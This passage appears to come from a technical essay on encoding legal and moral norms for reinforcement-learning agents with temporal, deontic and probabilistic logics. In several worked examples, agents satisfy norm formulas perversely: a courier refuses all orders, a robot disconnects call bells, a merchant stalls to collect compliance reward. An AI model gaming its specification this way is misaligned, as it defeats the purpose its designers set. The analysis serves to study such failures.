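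G((at_tree ∧ has_wood) → ¬X at_wood)

On the test map, the merchant now extracts and collects wood from only one tree, as it does under the supervisor. But suppose that the map also had a cell with cut wood already lying in it, just north of a tree. A merchant that stands at the tree with wood in its inventory could do either of these things:

| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extract wood from the tree | at_tree, has_wood | at_wood, has_wood |
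| Walk north to the cut wood | at_tree, has_wood | at_wood, has_wood |

The formula forbids both, although walking to a log harms no trees.

A longer description of "extract" would avoid most of these mistakes, because the merchant also has labels for the four neighbouring cells. If none of them contains wood, a merchant that goes from at_tree to at_wood must have extracted the wood. But a longer description doesn't always help. Suppose the merchant is at a tree, with another tree to the south, cut wood in each of the next two cells to the north, and nothing to the east or west of any of these cells. If it extracts, it will be at wood, with wood to the north and a tree to the south. If it walks north, the same labels will hold, because the tree it has just left is now to the south. Both actions start with the same labels and end with the same labels, so no formula about the states before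 and after can distinguish them.

### Labels for actions

The obvious solution is to give the actions labels of their own. In the original restraining bolt, the automaton reads only the labels of each state. Neufeld and colleagues changed this in 2024 so that it also reads the name of the action the agent takes, because norms often require or forbid an action regardless of the state that results. The stricter merchant norm can then be written as:

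G((at_tree ∧ has_wood) → ¬extract)

Walking north is not extracting, so the merchant may go to the log. The other examples become the equally simple G(red_light → stop) and G(driving → ¬drink), and a spilled cup no longer matters.

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues let the labelling function assign any set of labels to a state-action pair, which is more flexible than adding the action's name. For example, extracting at a tree could have the label "deforest", while extracting ore from a rock would not.

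None of this required changing the logic. Labels could even stay on states if each state also stored the agent's last action, though with eight actions this could multiply the number of states by about eight. Reading the action directly adds no states. So the problem with the log came from the agent's vocabulary and was easy to fix.

Someone still has to write the labelling function, which the 2025 paper takes as given. Writing it is easy in the merchant game because the verbs in the norms name the agent's own actions. A self-driving car's actions are small changes in steering and speed, while the traffic code refers to overtaking and giving way. Overtaking takes many steps, so no single state-action pair counts as overtaking. The engineer has to define it as a pattern over time, perhaps with another automaton.

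Labels on state-action pairs also can't depend on how an action turns out. A car that brakes on ice may or may not scrape a parked car, but the pair is the same either way, so the scrape has to be a label of the next state. If the run ends in that state, the agent takes no further action, so no pair includes the state and the automaton never reads the label. An engineer who wants the scrape to count must add a dummy action at the end of the run.

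### What the agent believes

Some norms depend on facts that nobody can observe by watching the agent. Suppose two hospital robots each tell a visitor that the pharmacy is open when it is closed. One has an old timetable and the other has the current one. If lying means saying what you believe to be false, only the robot with the current timetable has lied. But both robots said the same thing in the same circumstances, so any formula about observable events is true of both runs or of neither.

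Intention raises the same problem. A robot that opens a patient's file to check a dose and a robot that opens it to copy the address perform the same action. Copying the address would later reveal the difference, but if someone interrupts both robots before then, their runs are identical.

Legal duties often depend on such states of mind. For example, a provider's duty under the AI Act to recall an unlawful system depends on what the provider has reason to think.

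*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* adds beliefs to a logic of obligation ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). In its main example, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind. The car ought to move right to let it pass, but there may be a cyclist on that side. If B p means that the car believes p, there are two ways to protect the cyclist:

- O(¬move_right | B cyclist): don't move right if you believe there is a cyclist.
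- O(¬move_right | ¬B¬cyclist): don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist.

If the car has no belief either way, only the second norm forbids it to move right.

The paper also distinguishes an objective count of violations, based on the facts, from a subjective count, based on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the norms refer only to facts. The car ought to move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching (weight 1) and ought not to move right if there is a cyclist (weight 2). The car correctly believes that an emergency vehicle is approaching but doesn't know whether there is a cyclist. The table gives the total weight of the violations.

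| Decision | Objective, no cyclist | Objective, cyclist present | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The subjective count uses the worst case the car's beliefs allow, so staying is subjectively best. If there is in fact no cyclist, moving right would have been objectively better.

Assuming the worst makes the car very cautious. If it considered a cyclist 1% likely, moving right would have an expected weight of 0.02, compared with 1 for staying. The car would still stay, because it can't rule out a cyclist unless someone decides that 99% certainty counts as belief. The paper rejects averaging over the possibilities because they may not be equally likely. That is a good reason not to treat them equally, but a car that has probabilities could use them to calculate a weighted average.

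Judging a car only by its beliefs can also be too lenient. If a faulty camera leads the car to believe the road is clear, the car can move into a cyclist's path with a subjective count of 0 and an objective count of 2. The subjective count may be the fairer measure of blame, but it leaves out the danger to the cyclist.

### A car that doesn't look

The two counts agree under two conditions. One is that the agent's own beliefs settle whether each norm applies, which the paper calls locality. The other is truthfulness, meaning that whatever the agent believes about the facts is correct (it may still have no belief about some of them). To meet the first condition, the paper rewrites the norms for the car:

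- Move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist.
- Don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist.

With norms like these, finding the best decision reduces to weighted MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with good solvers. This approach has yet to be tested on realistic problems.

In the paper's version of the example, there is no cyclist, but the car has no belief about whether there is one. Staying violates neither norm, so it is the best decision on both counts. The emergency vehicle has to wait behind a car that could safely have moved.

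A car that never checks its right side would therefore never have to give way. We would blame a human driver for this, because she ought to have looked. The paper's language can require the car to look, since looking is an action, but someone has to think of adding that norm. The language can't require the car to know whether there is a cyclist, because it can't express a duty to have a belief.

Once norms refer to beliefs in this way, they can also be written in LTL. With a label for being unable to rule out a cyclist, the second norm is G(unsure_cyclist → ¬move_right). This is again a matter of vocabulary, but the label has to correspond to something in the agent. If a car tracks nearby objects and estimates how likely each one is, an engineer can choose a threshold and treat the estimates as beliefs. The merchant trained by Q-learning has only a table of expected rewards. A low number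 for walking north might mean that there are bandits to the north or that there is nothing to collect there, so an engineer can't read a belief about bandits from it. Other people's beliefs and intentions are even harder to label, because the agent has to guess them from what people do.

### Reasonable care

Unlike beliefs, which are at least facts about the agent, some legal terms don't correspond to any fixed set of facts. The standard account of such terms comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars, buses and motorcycles are clearly vehicles, but the word doesn't settle whether bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car count, so whoever applies the rule has to choose. Hart calls this the "open texture" of legal rules.

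He remarks that situations do not come to us already "labelled as instances of the general rule", but in a labelled Markov decision process they do. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* illustrates Neufeld's approach with a state that has the labels "fence" and "red_fence", which together trigger a violation. Someone has to decide that the object is a fence before the agent gets these labels. If the owner of the cottage plants a thick hedge, the engineer can't determine from the rule against fences which label to use.

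According to Hart, more detailed rules can't solve this completely, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances and haven't decided what they want in the cases they haven't foreseen. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has decided that quiet matters more than driving through it, but not whether it matters more than children's toys. Hart says that rules could settle everything in advance only if the world had a finite number of features and we knew all the ways they could combine. The synthesis algorithm works in such a world, since it goes through every subset of a finite list of labels.

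The problem is worse for some rules than for others. Hart thinks a fixed rule suits killing, because few considerations can outweigh a human life and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to describe. A fixed rule also suits choosing which side of the road to drive on, because it matters mainly that everyone can tell what the rule requires. In cases of negligence, the law instead requires people to take reasonable care, which means taking precautions that prevent substantial harm without sacrificing too much else. Stopping to look and listen for traffic is usually little trouble, but the delay may do serious harm if the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. People may learn only afterwards, from a court, what reasonable care required of them.

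### Who assigns the label

One can reply that temporal logic doesn't cause these problems. The formula G(driving → reasonable_care) is a correct compliance specification for the duty of care, provided that the label reasonable_care is true exactly when the driver takes reasonable care. Deontic logic needs the same information, because a theorem prover can't infer whether a driver took reasonable care from the obligation to take it.

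The reply is right about the logic, but it leaves almost all the work to whoever assigns the label. Deciding whether reasonable_care is true at a given step is hard, and a court would have to answer the same question. Once the labels are assigned, checking that reasonable_care is true at every step is trivial.

An engineer could define the label in terms of things the car can measure. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes work that does this for German traffic law, including the duty to keep a safe distance. Suppose she defines a safe distance as the distance the car covers in two seconds, which is 60 metres at 30 metres per second. The agent now has a clear rule to learn, but 60 metres is far too short on ice. Hart calls this freezing the meaning of a rule, and says it makes the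 law predictable by settling future cases "in the dark".

The survey mentions that temporal logics can also measure how robustly a car complies. Such a measure could distinguish a gap of 59 metres from one of 5 metres when both violate the rule. But it compares the gap with the engineer's threshold, so a gap of 100 metres would score as comfortably safe even on ice.

Defeasible rules can improve the definition. The engineer could write that a two-second gap normally counts as safe, and add a stronger rule that it doesn't count as safe on ice. Courts develop standards from case to case in a similar way. But if the agent has no label for ice, the engineer can't write the exception, and she may not realise she needs one until a car has crashed.

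She could instead leave the label to human judges. They can consider circumstances that nobody foresaw, but they can't judge every step of the thousands of episodes that training takes. A program trained on their past judgments could label every step. The program would then determine what counts as reasonable, including in situations unlike any the judges saw, and the formula would not show how.

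Whichever method the designer chooses, a guarantee that the agent satisfies the formula ensures compliance with the norm only to the extent that the label matches the norm's own term. A car may keep a two-second gap with probability 1 and its owner may still lose in court, because the judge will consider whether 60 metres was a safe distance on that road that night.

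## Norms about chances, counts and comparisons between runs

Even if every term in a norm had a perfect label, LTL could not express every norm, because it can't describe every set of runs. This is why Neufeld and colleagues qualified their conjecture about compliance specifications. The logician Kamp showed that LTL can describe exactly those sets of runs that first-order logic over the steps of a run can describe, a result Wolper (1983) recounts in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*. First-order logic can express "for every step at which the light is red, there is a later step at which it is green", and anything else built from labels, the order of steps, "every" and "some".

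That qualification assumes that every norm defines a set of runs. Norms that involve counting do, though LTL can't express some of those sets. But norms about equal treatment, keeping options open or risk don't divide single runs into good and bad ones, so no logic of single runs can express them.

### Every second step

Suppose a nurse robot must check on a patient at every second step, starting at step 0, and may also check at other steps. One might try a formula under which checking and not checking alternate:

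check ∧ G(check → X¬check) ∧ G(¬check → X check)

This formula is too strict, as Wolper points out for a formula of this form. It is false of a robot that checks at every step, even though that robot complies with the norm.

Wolper proves that no LTL formula expresses this norm. A run in which the robot checks at every step except one complies if the missed step is odd-numbered and violates the norm if it is even-numbered. Wolper shows that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value for all such runs in which the missed step comes after step n. A formula with five X's therefore can't distinguish missing step 6 from missing step 7, though only the run that misses step 7 complies.

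The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. Each X moves one step closer to the gap, so n of them can't reach a gap more than n steps away. G, F and U range over all later steps, but each smaller formula inside them has the same truth value at every step far enough before the gap, so adding one more such step doesn't change the result.

Linear dynamic logic, the richer logic that Neufeld and colleagues proposed for weak compliance, can express this norm. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) describes its two operators as guarded versions of "always" and "eventually". The formula [r]φ means that φ holds after every initial stretch of the run that matches the regular expression r. The robot's norm becomes:

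[(true; true)*] check

The expression "true; true" matches any two steps, and the star repeats it any number of times, so the robot has to check after 0, 2, 4, … steps. According to *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014), the logic has the full power of regular expressions on finite runs, so it can describe whatever a finite automaton can recognise.

This extra expressive power adds little computational difficulty. Deciding whether any run satisfies a given LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, which means it needs a manageable amount of memory but may take a very long time. The same problem for Wolper's extension of LTL, which adds an operator for each regular pattern, is in the same class. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2021) shows that the problem is also in PSPACE for a variant as expressive as linear dynamic logic on finite runs. For training, the robot's norm needs an automaton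 with only three states: check due, no check due, and check missed.

This limit affects few real norms. A hospital that wants a check "every two hours" usually means that no two hours should pass without one, which LTL can express as G(check ∨ X check). A port that has to inspect every tenth container must count in cycles, but an engineer can add a counter that sets the label "tenth" and then use G(tenth → inspect). LTL can also express a fixed maximum, such as "at most two warnings", as ¬F(warn ∧ X F(warn ∧ X F warn)).

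### As many repayments as breaches

No finite automaton can count without an upper limit. Suppose that by the end of a run, an agent must have made exactly as many repayments as it has committed breaches, and that an automaton with k states recognises the runs that comply. There are k + 1 possible numbers of breaches from 0 to k but only k states, so two of these numbers, say 3 and 5, must leave the automaton in the same state. If three repayments then follow in each run, the automaton ends in the same state both times, so it accepts both runs or rejects both, although only the first complies.

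Linear dynamic logic doesn't help, because each of its formulas is equivalent to a finite automaton. One can instead use a counter that records the outstanding debt, and pair it with the agent's state as one would an automaton. If episodes last 200 steps, with at most one breach per step and no repayments in advance, the debt is between 0 and 200, so the combined process has 201 times as many states.

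The maximum length also removes the impossibility, because finitely many labels allow only finitely many runs of up to 200 steps. An LTLf formula could list all the compliant runs, though it would be absurdly long. The theorem is therefore mainly of mathematical interest for agents that train in short episodes, but these agents still have to learn in a much larger state space. A count also doesn't show which breach a repayment was for, which was the difficulty with the data sets under the Privacy Act.

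### Treating like cases alike

Suppose an agent decides on loans, with one applicant per run, and must treat applicants with equally good credit records alike wherever they live. Here are three policies for applicants with good records:

| Policy | Northern applicant | Southern applicant | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approved | Approved | Yes |
| B | Refused | Refused | Yes |
| C | Approved | Refused | No |

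A specification that accepts both policy A and policy B must accept the run in which a northern applicant gets a loan and the run in which a southern applicant doesn't get one. Policy C has only these two runs, so the specification must accept it too. This argument applies to any specification that accepts or rejects runs one at a time, not only to those written in LTL.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperties" for conditions on whole sets of runs. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* notes that they capture important security policies that conditions on single runs can't. The logic HyperLTL extends LTL with "for all runs" (∀) and "there is a run" (∃), and attaches to each label the name of the run it belongs to. The loan norm is then:

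∀τ ∀τ′ ((good_τ ∧ good_τ′) → (F approved_τ ↔ F approved_τ′))

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents on such formulas. In one example, a firefighter and a medic move around a burning 3 × 3 grid. They must put out three fires and rescue two people while staying close together, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire. The formula requires that for every path the firefighter might take, there is a suitable path for the medic. The method replaces "there is a path" with a function that chooses the medic's path in response to the firefighter's. It then scores how well the two paths satisfy the formula and uses the score as the reward. Hsu and colleagues report better results than the baselines they chose.

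Formulas that mix ∀ and ∃ in this way are much harder to reason about, and no algorithm can decide for every HyperLTL formula whether any set of runs could satisfy it. The loan norm needs only ∀, but training an agent to maximise the probability that a random pair of runs satisfies the norm would still be risky. If 1% of applicants come from the south, only about 2% of pairs include one applicant from each area, and Policy C would satisfy the formula on the other 98%.

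A designer can avoid HyperLTL by letting the agent handle many applicants in one run. The LTL formula ¬(F(good ∧ approved) ∧ F(good ∧ refused)) then catches policy C as soon as a good applicant from each area has appeared. It doesn't catch policy C in a run where every applicant comes from the north, although the agent would have refused a southerner. Bans on discrimination are common in law, so this limit matters far more in practice than the limits on counting.

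Kestrel Institute points out that a shield can make a compliant agent violate some hyperproperties by removing some of its runs. For example, a norm might require that whenever a northern applicant can get a loan, a southern applicant with the same record can too. A shield that blocks loans in the south for some other reason would break this norm. This problem doesn't arise when every run of an agent satisfies an LTL formula, because the runs that remain after shielding still satisfy it.

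### Keeping a way out open

A drone exploring a cave might be required to always keep a way out. In one cave, the drone can hover or leave at any step. In another, a rockfall has closed the exit, so the drone can only hover. The drone in the first cave complies even if it hovers forever, because it could leave. A specification that judges each run separately, using only whether the drone is outside at each step, must therefore accept the run in which the drone hovers forever. That is also the only run in the second cave, so the specification accepts the trapped drone too, although it has no way out.

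The norm is about what the drone could do, and branching-time logics can express this because they describe the tree of possible continuations from each state. In computation tree logic, which is one of them, the norm is AG EF outside, which means that at every step of every run (AG), some continuation eventually leads outside (EF). Replacing LTL with a branching-time logic can also make some properties impossible to express. Graf (1984) proved that a linear-time logic and a branching-time logic can each express a property that the other can't.

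If the engineer has a map of the cave, it is easier to have a program search backwards from the entrance and attach the label "escape" to every state from which a route out exists. The search checks each possible move about once. The norm then becomes G escape, which is ordinary LTL, so the difficulty is again one of vocabulary. But the label requires a model of the environment, which a drone exploring an unknown cave doesn't have.

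### A risk below one per cent

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds and should avoid a playground on the way. Suppose the norm is to keep the risk of flying over the playground below 1%. This norm applies to the drone's policy, so a single flight can't violate it. Now suppose one drone flies over the playground once in a thousand flights and another does so on every second flight. If both have the same possible flights, a specification that accepts all the flights of the first also accepts all the flights of the second, even though the second breaks the norm.

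Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is the usual language for such norms. Once the drone's policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain. The formula P<0.01[F playground] is true of a state if the probability of ever reaching the playground from that state is below 0.01. PCTL also allows nesting, as in P≥0.9[F P<0.01[F playground]], which means that, with probability at least 0.9, the drone gets to a state from which its probability of ever reaching the playground is below 0.01.

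The norm must specify what period the 1% covers. If it applies to each flight, the chance of at least one incident in 100 independent flights is up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it applies to the drone's whole life and the drone is never retired, even a tiny constant risk per flight breaks the norm, because an incident will eventually happen with probability 1. PCTL's time-limited version of U allows norms such as "below 1% within the next 500 steps".

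*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* points out that the threshold need not be arbitrary, since engineers often derive it from the failure rates of components and a wider safety case. With a full model, checking whether an agent meets the threshold is straightforward, because the probabilities are the solution of a system of linear equations. Without a model, checking requires trials. It takes 299 independent flights without an incident to be 95% confident that the risk per flight is below 1%, and about three million to be as confident that it is below one in a million.

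### Obligations that come from the best policy

In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's expected act utilitarianism, PCTL formulas describe states of affairs, and an additional operator expresses that the agent ought to ensure them. As in the murder example, an agent ought to ensure whatever all its best actions guarantee.

In the basic logic, an agent's obligations depend only on what its present action guarantees. Suppose the drone's best plan is to enter a corridor now and turn south at the end, which keeps it away from the playground. Entering the corridor doesn't guarantee that it will stay away, because it could still turn north later, so the basic logic gives it no duty to avoid the playground. The 2024 paper adds "strategic" obligations, which depend on what the agent's optimal policy guarantees if the agent always follows it. Under these, the drone ought to avoid the playground.

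To check a strategic obligation, their program computes the optimal policy, deletes every action the policy doesn't choose, and passes the resulting Markov chain to a standard model checker. They tried it on a model of a cart balancing a pole. The model has 50,000 states and over three million transitions. Each obligation in their published results took 21 to 25 seconds to check on an ordinary laptop processor.

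These duties depend on the reward, so if it favours a short route across the playground, the drone has no obligation to stay away. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore also modify the policy until it satisfies the PCTL formula, without changing the reward. The obligation then no longer follows from the reward that the drone maximises. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement* assumes a second, implicit reward that makes the obligation true, but acknowledges that this is circular, because saying which runs deserve the most of this reward already requires a logical description of the norm. The algorithms in both papers avoid the problem because they use only the PCTL formula.

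### Changing the drone's policy

In the test, each of the drone's moves succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes it in a wrong direction. It had to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75, although 0.998 was possible. Avoiding the playground makes the route almost twice as long. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared several ways to adjust the policy in small steps:

| Method | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
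|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward only | Near 0 | 142 |
| Improve reward and probability together | Near 1 | Just under 110 |
| Improve probability when below 0.75, otherwise reward | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

The last method gains utility by using up the violations it is allowed, so its drone crosses the playground on about one flight in four. A threshold gives the agent no reason to be safer than it has to be. The probability of compliance also oscillates around 0.75, so a designer must stop at a point where it is at least 0.75. In 24 random grid worlds where the agent didn't know the rewards in advance, the average probability of compliance levelled off below the threshold.

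A conditional norm shows how easy it is to write the wrong formula. The drone may fly over the playground if it visits a checkpoint, where staff inspect its cargo. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write this as:

P≥0.75[F playground] → P≥0.9[F checkpoint]

A drone that crosses the playground on 70% of its flights and never visits the checkpoint satisfies the formula, because 70% is below the 75% threshold, which makes the condition false. The formula compares two overall probabilities, but the norm connects two events on the same flight. The formula P≤0.1[¬checkpoint U playground] is closer to the norm because it limits the chance of reaching the playground without visiting the checkpoint first.

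### Improving a policy one state at a time

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement* starts from a policy that satisfies the PCTL constraint and goes through the states in turn. At each state, it considers only the actions that keep the probability of satisfying the formula at or above the threshold, and switches to the one with the highest value if that increases the expected reward. The paper offers a proof that this procedure always ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and that no permitted change at a single state can improve.

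The proof has a gap. Suppose the drone must reach the hospital with probability at least 0.8. It gets from its base to a relay station with probability 0.9 and otherwise crashes. From the station it always reaches the hospital, so the probability at the base is 0.9. At the station, another action brings more reward but reaches the hospital with probability only 0.8. The algorithm accepts this action because 0.8 meets the threshold at the station. The probability at the base then falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which violates the constraint. Recalculating the probability at the starting state before accepting a change would repair the algorithm.

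Even when the constraint holds, the result may be far from the best policy. On a six-state model of a robot, the algorithm stopped at a value of 26.03 when 78.71 was possible. Occasional random changes can help it escape such dead ends. With a harder constraint on the same model, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 attempts, even though the model is small enough that every policy can be tried.

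The algorithm is also limited to policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and such policies can't satisfy some norms. Suppose a nurse robot has enough power for one trip and must reach each of two patients with probability at least 0.5. If it always makes the same choice, it never reaches one of them, but tossing a coin satisfies both requirements. Other norms require memory. The drone policy that visited the checkpoint had an expected utility below 40, partly because it couldn't switch to the faster route after the visit.

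*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) notes that policies for even restricted parts of PCTL need both randomness and memory. If policies may depend on the whole history, no algorithm can find a suitable policy for every PCTL formula. The paper therefore defines a smaller language for safety requirements and gives a method for computing policies. In this language, one can nest probabilities and require the agent to avoid several things at once. It should be enough for the playground norm, but not for the nurse's duty to reach both patients, because it is designed for avoiding states, not reaching them.

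## What an agent learns from a pass-or-fail verdict

An agent can behave badly even when its engineer has the right formula for a norm and accurate labels for every state. A formula is only true or false of a run, whereas reinforcement learning needs a signal that favours some actions over others. Engineers have mostly got that signal by training the agent to maximise the probability that the formula is true, blocking actions that are likely to make it false, or rewarding the agent at every step at which it holds.

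### From a formula to a signal

To maximise the probability of satisfying a formula, one looks for regions of the combined process of agent and automaton where the agent can stay forever while the automaton keeps accepting the run. Kasenberg and Scheutz explain that the maximum probability of satisfying the formula equals the maximum probability of reaching such a region.

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to learn how to satisfy the formula from a reward. Hasanbeig and colleagues reward the agent whenever the automaton enters a state that it needs to keep visiting. They prove that if the discount factor is close enough to 1, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

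How close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment. Suppose a robot must eventually return a borrowed tool. A slow route always succeeds but takes 100 steps, while a shortcut takes one step and loses the tool one time in ten. If success is worth 1 and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted value is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, for the slow route and 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, for the shortcut. The robot therefore takes the shortcut, although the slow route is more likely to succeed. It would take the slow route only if γ were above about 0.9989. Hasanbeig and colleagues propose, as one option, discounting only at steps that bring a reward, so that a long wait does not reduce the value of success.

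Neufeld and colleagues explain that a shield can act before the agent chooses, by offering it only safe actions, or afterward, by replacing a chosen action that would cause a violation. An agent with the second kind of shield may never learn the norm. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that in one such system the trained policy always needs the shield, because the shield turns unsafe actions into safe ones.

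The third method is the restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. De Giacomo and colleagues imagine one party that builds the agent and an independent authority that wants to restrain it. The authority describes the world with its own set of features and attaches a reward to a formula. The agent receives this reward, in addition to its own, at each step where the formula is true of the run so far.

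Rewarding an agent when a formula becomes true works well for tasks. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, uses a computer game in which a character can build a bridge by collecting wood and iron and then using a factory. The formula for this task becomes true when the character finishes it, which is the right time for a reward. But the paper also gives a conditional rule, G(is_night → at_shelter), which requires the character to be at the shelter whenever it is night. That formula is true of the run from the first minute of daylight, before the character has done anything.

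### Ninety violations against one

Suppose a delivery robot must stay off a cycle path, and each step on the path is a violation. It has two routes to its customer. Route B always crosses the path, which takes one step. Route A uses a side street that is closed nine days out of ten, and when the street is closed the robot must travel 100 steps along the path.

| Route | Probability of full compliance | Violations when it doesn't comply | Expected violations |
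|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 100 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the probability of satisfying G¬on_path takes route A. It would still take route A if the detour were 1,000 steps long, because the formula is false whether a run has one violation or a thousand. A shield that ranks actions by their risk of leading to a violation also favours route A, where the risk is 90%, over route B, where it is 100%.

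Some norms do work like this. If the robot must not reveal a secret, telling a second person may do little further harm, and a 10% chance of keeping the secret is better than none. But every extra step on the cycle path puts more cyclists in danger, and the formula cannot represent that added danger.

When the robot takes route A and finds the street closed, its first step on the path makes the formula permanently false, so nothing it does in the remaining 99 steps can affect the probability of satisfying it. If there is a gap in the kerb after ten steps, the robot has no reason to use it. If it also earns a reward for fast deliveries, it will behave from then on as if there were no norm.

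If the city closes the side street permanently, every route to the customer has zero probability of obeying the norm before the robot sets out. Crossing the path once is then rated the same as riding up and down it all day. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* defines a norm conflict as any situation in which the agent has zero probability of obeying all its norms. By that definition, the closed street creates a conflict even with only one norm. A shield also can't separate the two cases, because every action that leads to the customer carries a 100% risk of violation. It must either allow all of those actions or keep the robot at home.

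Hasanbeig and colleagues partly resolve such ties. When no policy can satisfy the formula, their method looks for the one that comes closest, measured by how many of the automaton's accepting sets its runs visit. (An accepting set is a group of states the automaton must keep returning to.) Suppose a robot must patrol two wards forever and one is locked. Patrolling the open ward comes closer to satisfying the formula than patrolling neither, so the robot patrols it.

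This measure doesn't help on the cycle path because it counts the parts of a task that the agent completes, not violations. The automaton for G¬on_path has a single accepting set, its state for "no violation so far". A run with one step on the path and a run with 100 both visit that set at the start and then leave it permanently.

### Keeping promises by never making any

An agent can satisfy G(q → p) by making p true whenever q is, or by ensuring that q is never true, in which case the formula is vacuously true. Suppose a courier robot must keep its promises, expressed as G(due → delivered), where "due" is true when a promised delivery falls due. Suppose also that it can keep each promise with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It satisfies the formula with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, if it accepts 20 orders, and with certainty if it accepts none, so a courier trained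 to maximise this probability will refuse every order.

Whether it is a fault to avoid the situation in which a norm applies depends on the norm. Someone who avoids drink-driving by leaving the car at home when going to a party serves the law's purpose. A driver who picks a route without traffic lights wrongs nobody. The courier breaks no promises, but it is useless. The worst cases involve duties to respond to other people. If a hospital robot must go to any patient who rings a bell, G(bell → X attending), it can comply by disconnecting the bells.

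The formula can't separate the good cases from the bad ones. "If the bell rings, attend" and "if you aren't going to attend, see that the bell doesn't ring" have the same compliant runs, as do the two norms about red lights. An engineer who wants to rule out the second reading has to add another norm, such as a ban on touching the bells, and anticipate the robot's other options, such as shutting the patient's door.

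Rewarding the courier separately for each delivery helps only if that reward can outweigh some risk of a broken promise. A method that first maximises the probability of compliance, and uses the delivery reward only to break ties, will still select a policy of accepting no orders. Accepting an order carries a 5% risk of a violation, so a shield that blocks every action with more than, say, a 1% risk will also prevent the courier from accepting any.

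### The merchant who stays with the bandits

The restraining bolt adds a reward r for compliance to the agent's own rewards. The engineer has to choose r, and a large enough profit can still outweigh a violation. Neufeld and colleagues prove that as long as the trigger of a conditional norm is false, the automaton of its compliance specification stays in an accepting state. The agent therefore collects r at every step, whether it is fulfilling the norm or the norm doesn't apply. They demonstrate the resulting problem in a small version of their merchant game.

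The merchant starts in a dangerous cell, under attack by bandits. It earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. There is one rock and one tree on the way, and the norm forbids extracting wood, so the compliance specification is G(at_tree → ¬extract). Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies:

- Obey: fight the bandits, extract ore at step 2, leave the tree alone and sell the ore at step 10.
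- Cut: do the same, but also extract wood at step 4 and sell it at step 10.
- Stall: keep trying to escape, which always fails, until the damage reaches its maximum after 15 attempts and costs 50 points.

In their calculation, the bolt pays r at steps 0 to 9 if the merchant obeys. If it cuts the tree, it misses the payment for step 4. If it stalls, it gets r at steps 0 to 14. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

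| Policy | Value | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) | 75.37 + 6.513r |
| Cut | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ | 143.04 + 5.857r |
| Stall | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ | 7.941r − 10.29 |

Obeying must be worth more than cutting the tree, which requires rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.14. The reward that the merchant misses by cutting the tree must therefore exceed the 50 points for the wood plus the discounted 100 points for selling it.

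Obeying must also be worth more than stalling. The merchant that stalls collects five extra payments, at steps 10 to 14, so the condition is:

r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵

With γ = 0.9 this becomes 1.428r < 85.66, so r must be below 59.99. No value of r is both above 103.14 and below 59.99. At r = 50 the merchant cuts down the tree, and at r = 110 it stays with the bandits.

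A different discount factor would help. With γ = 0.8, any r between about 76.2 and 123.3 meets both conditions. But Neufeld and colleagues object that someone may already have tuned γ for the merchant's main task, and it might then not be possible to change it for one norm.

But the lower bound of 103.14 is too high for the bolt as they define it. A formula that begins with G stays false once the merchant has violated it, so a merchant that cuts the tree should lose its reward for each of steps 4 to 9, not just for step 4. The condition is then r(1 + γ + … + γ⁵) > 50 + 100γ⁶, or r > 22.0. A reward of 40 would satisfy both bounds.

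It still wouldn't produce a good merchant, because the comparison leaves out a fourth policy: try to escape for a few steps, then fight and go to market as usual. Each step of delay adds one more reward of r at the end of the journey, worth rγ¹⁰ = 0.349r, and postpones the 75.37 points for the ore by one step, which reduces their value by a tenth. Delaying therefore gives a higher return whenever r is above 21.6. The merchant obeys only if r is above 22.0 and sets off promptly only if r is below 21.6, so no value of r works, although the two thresholds are close.

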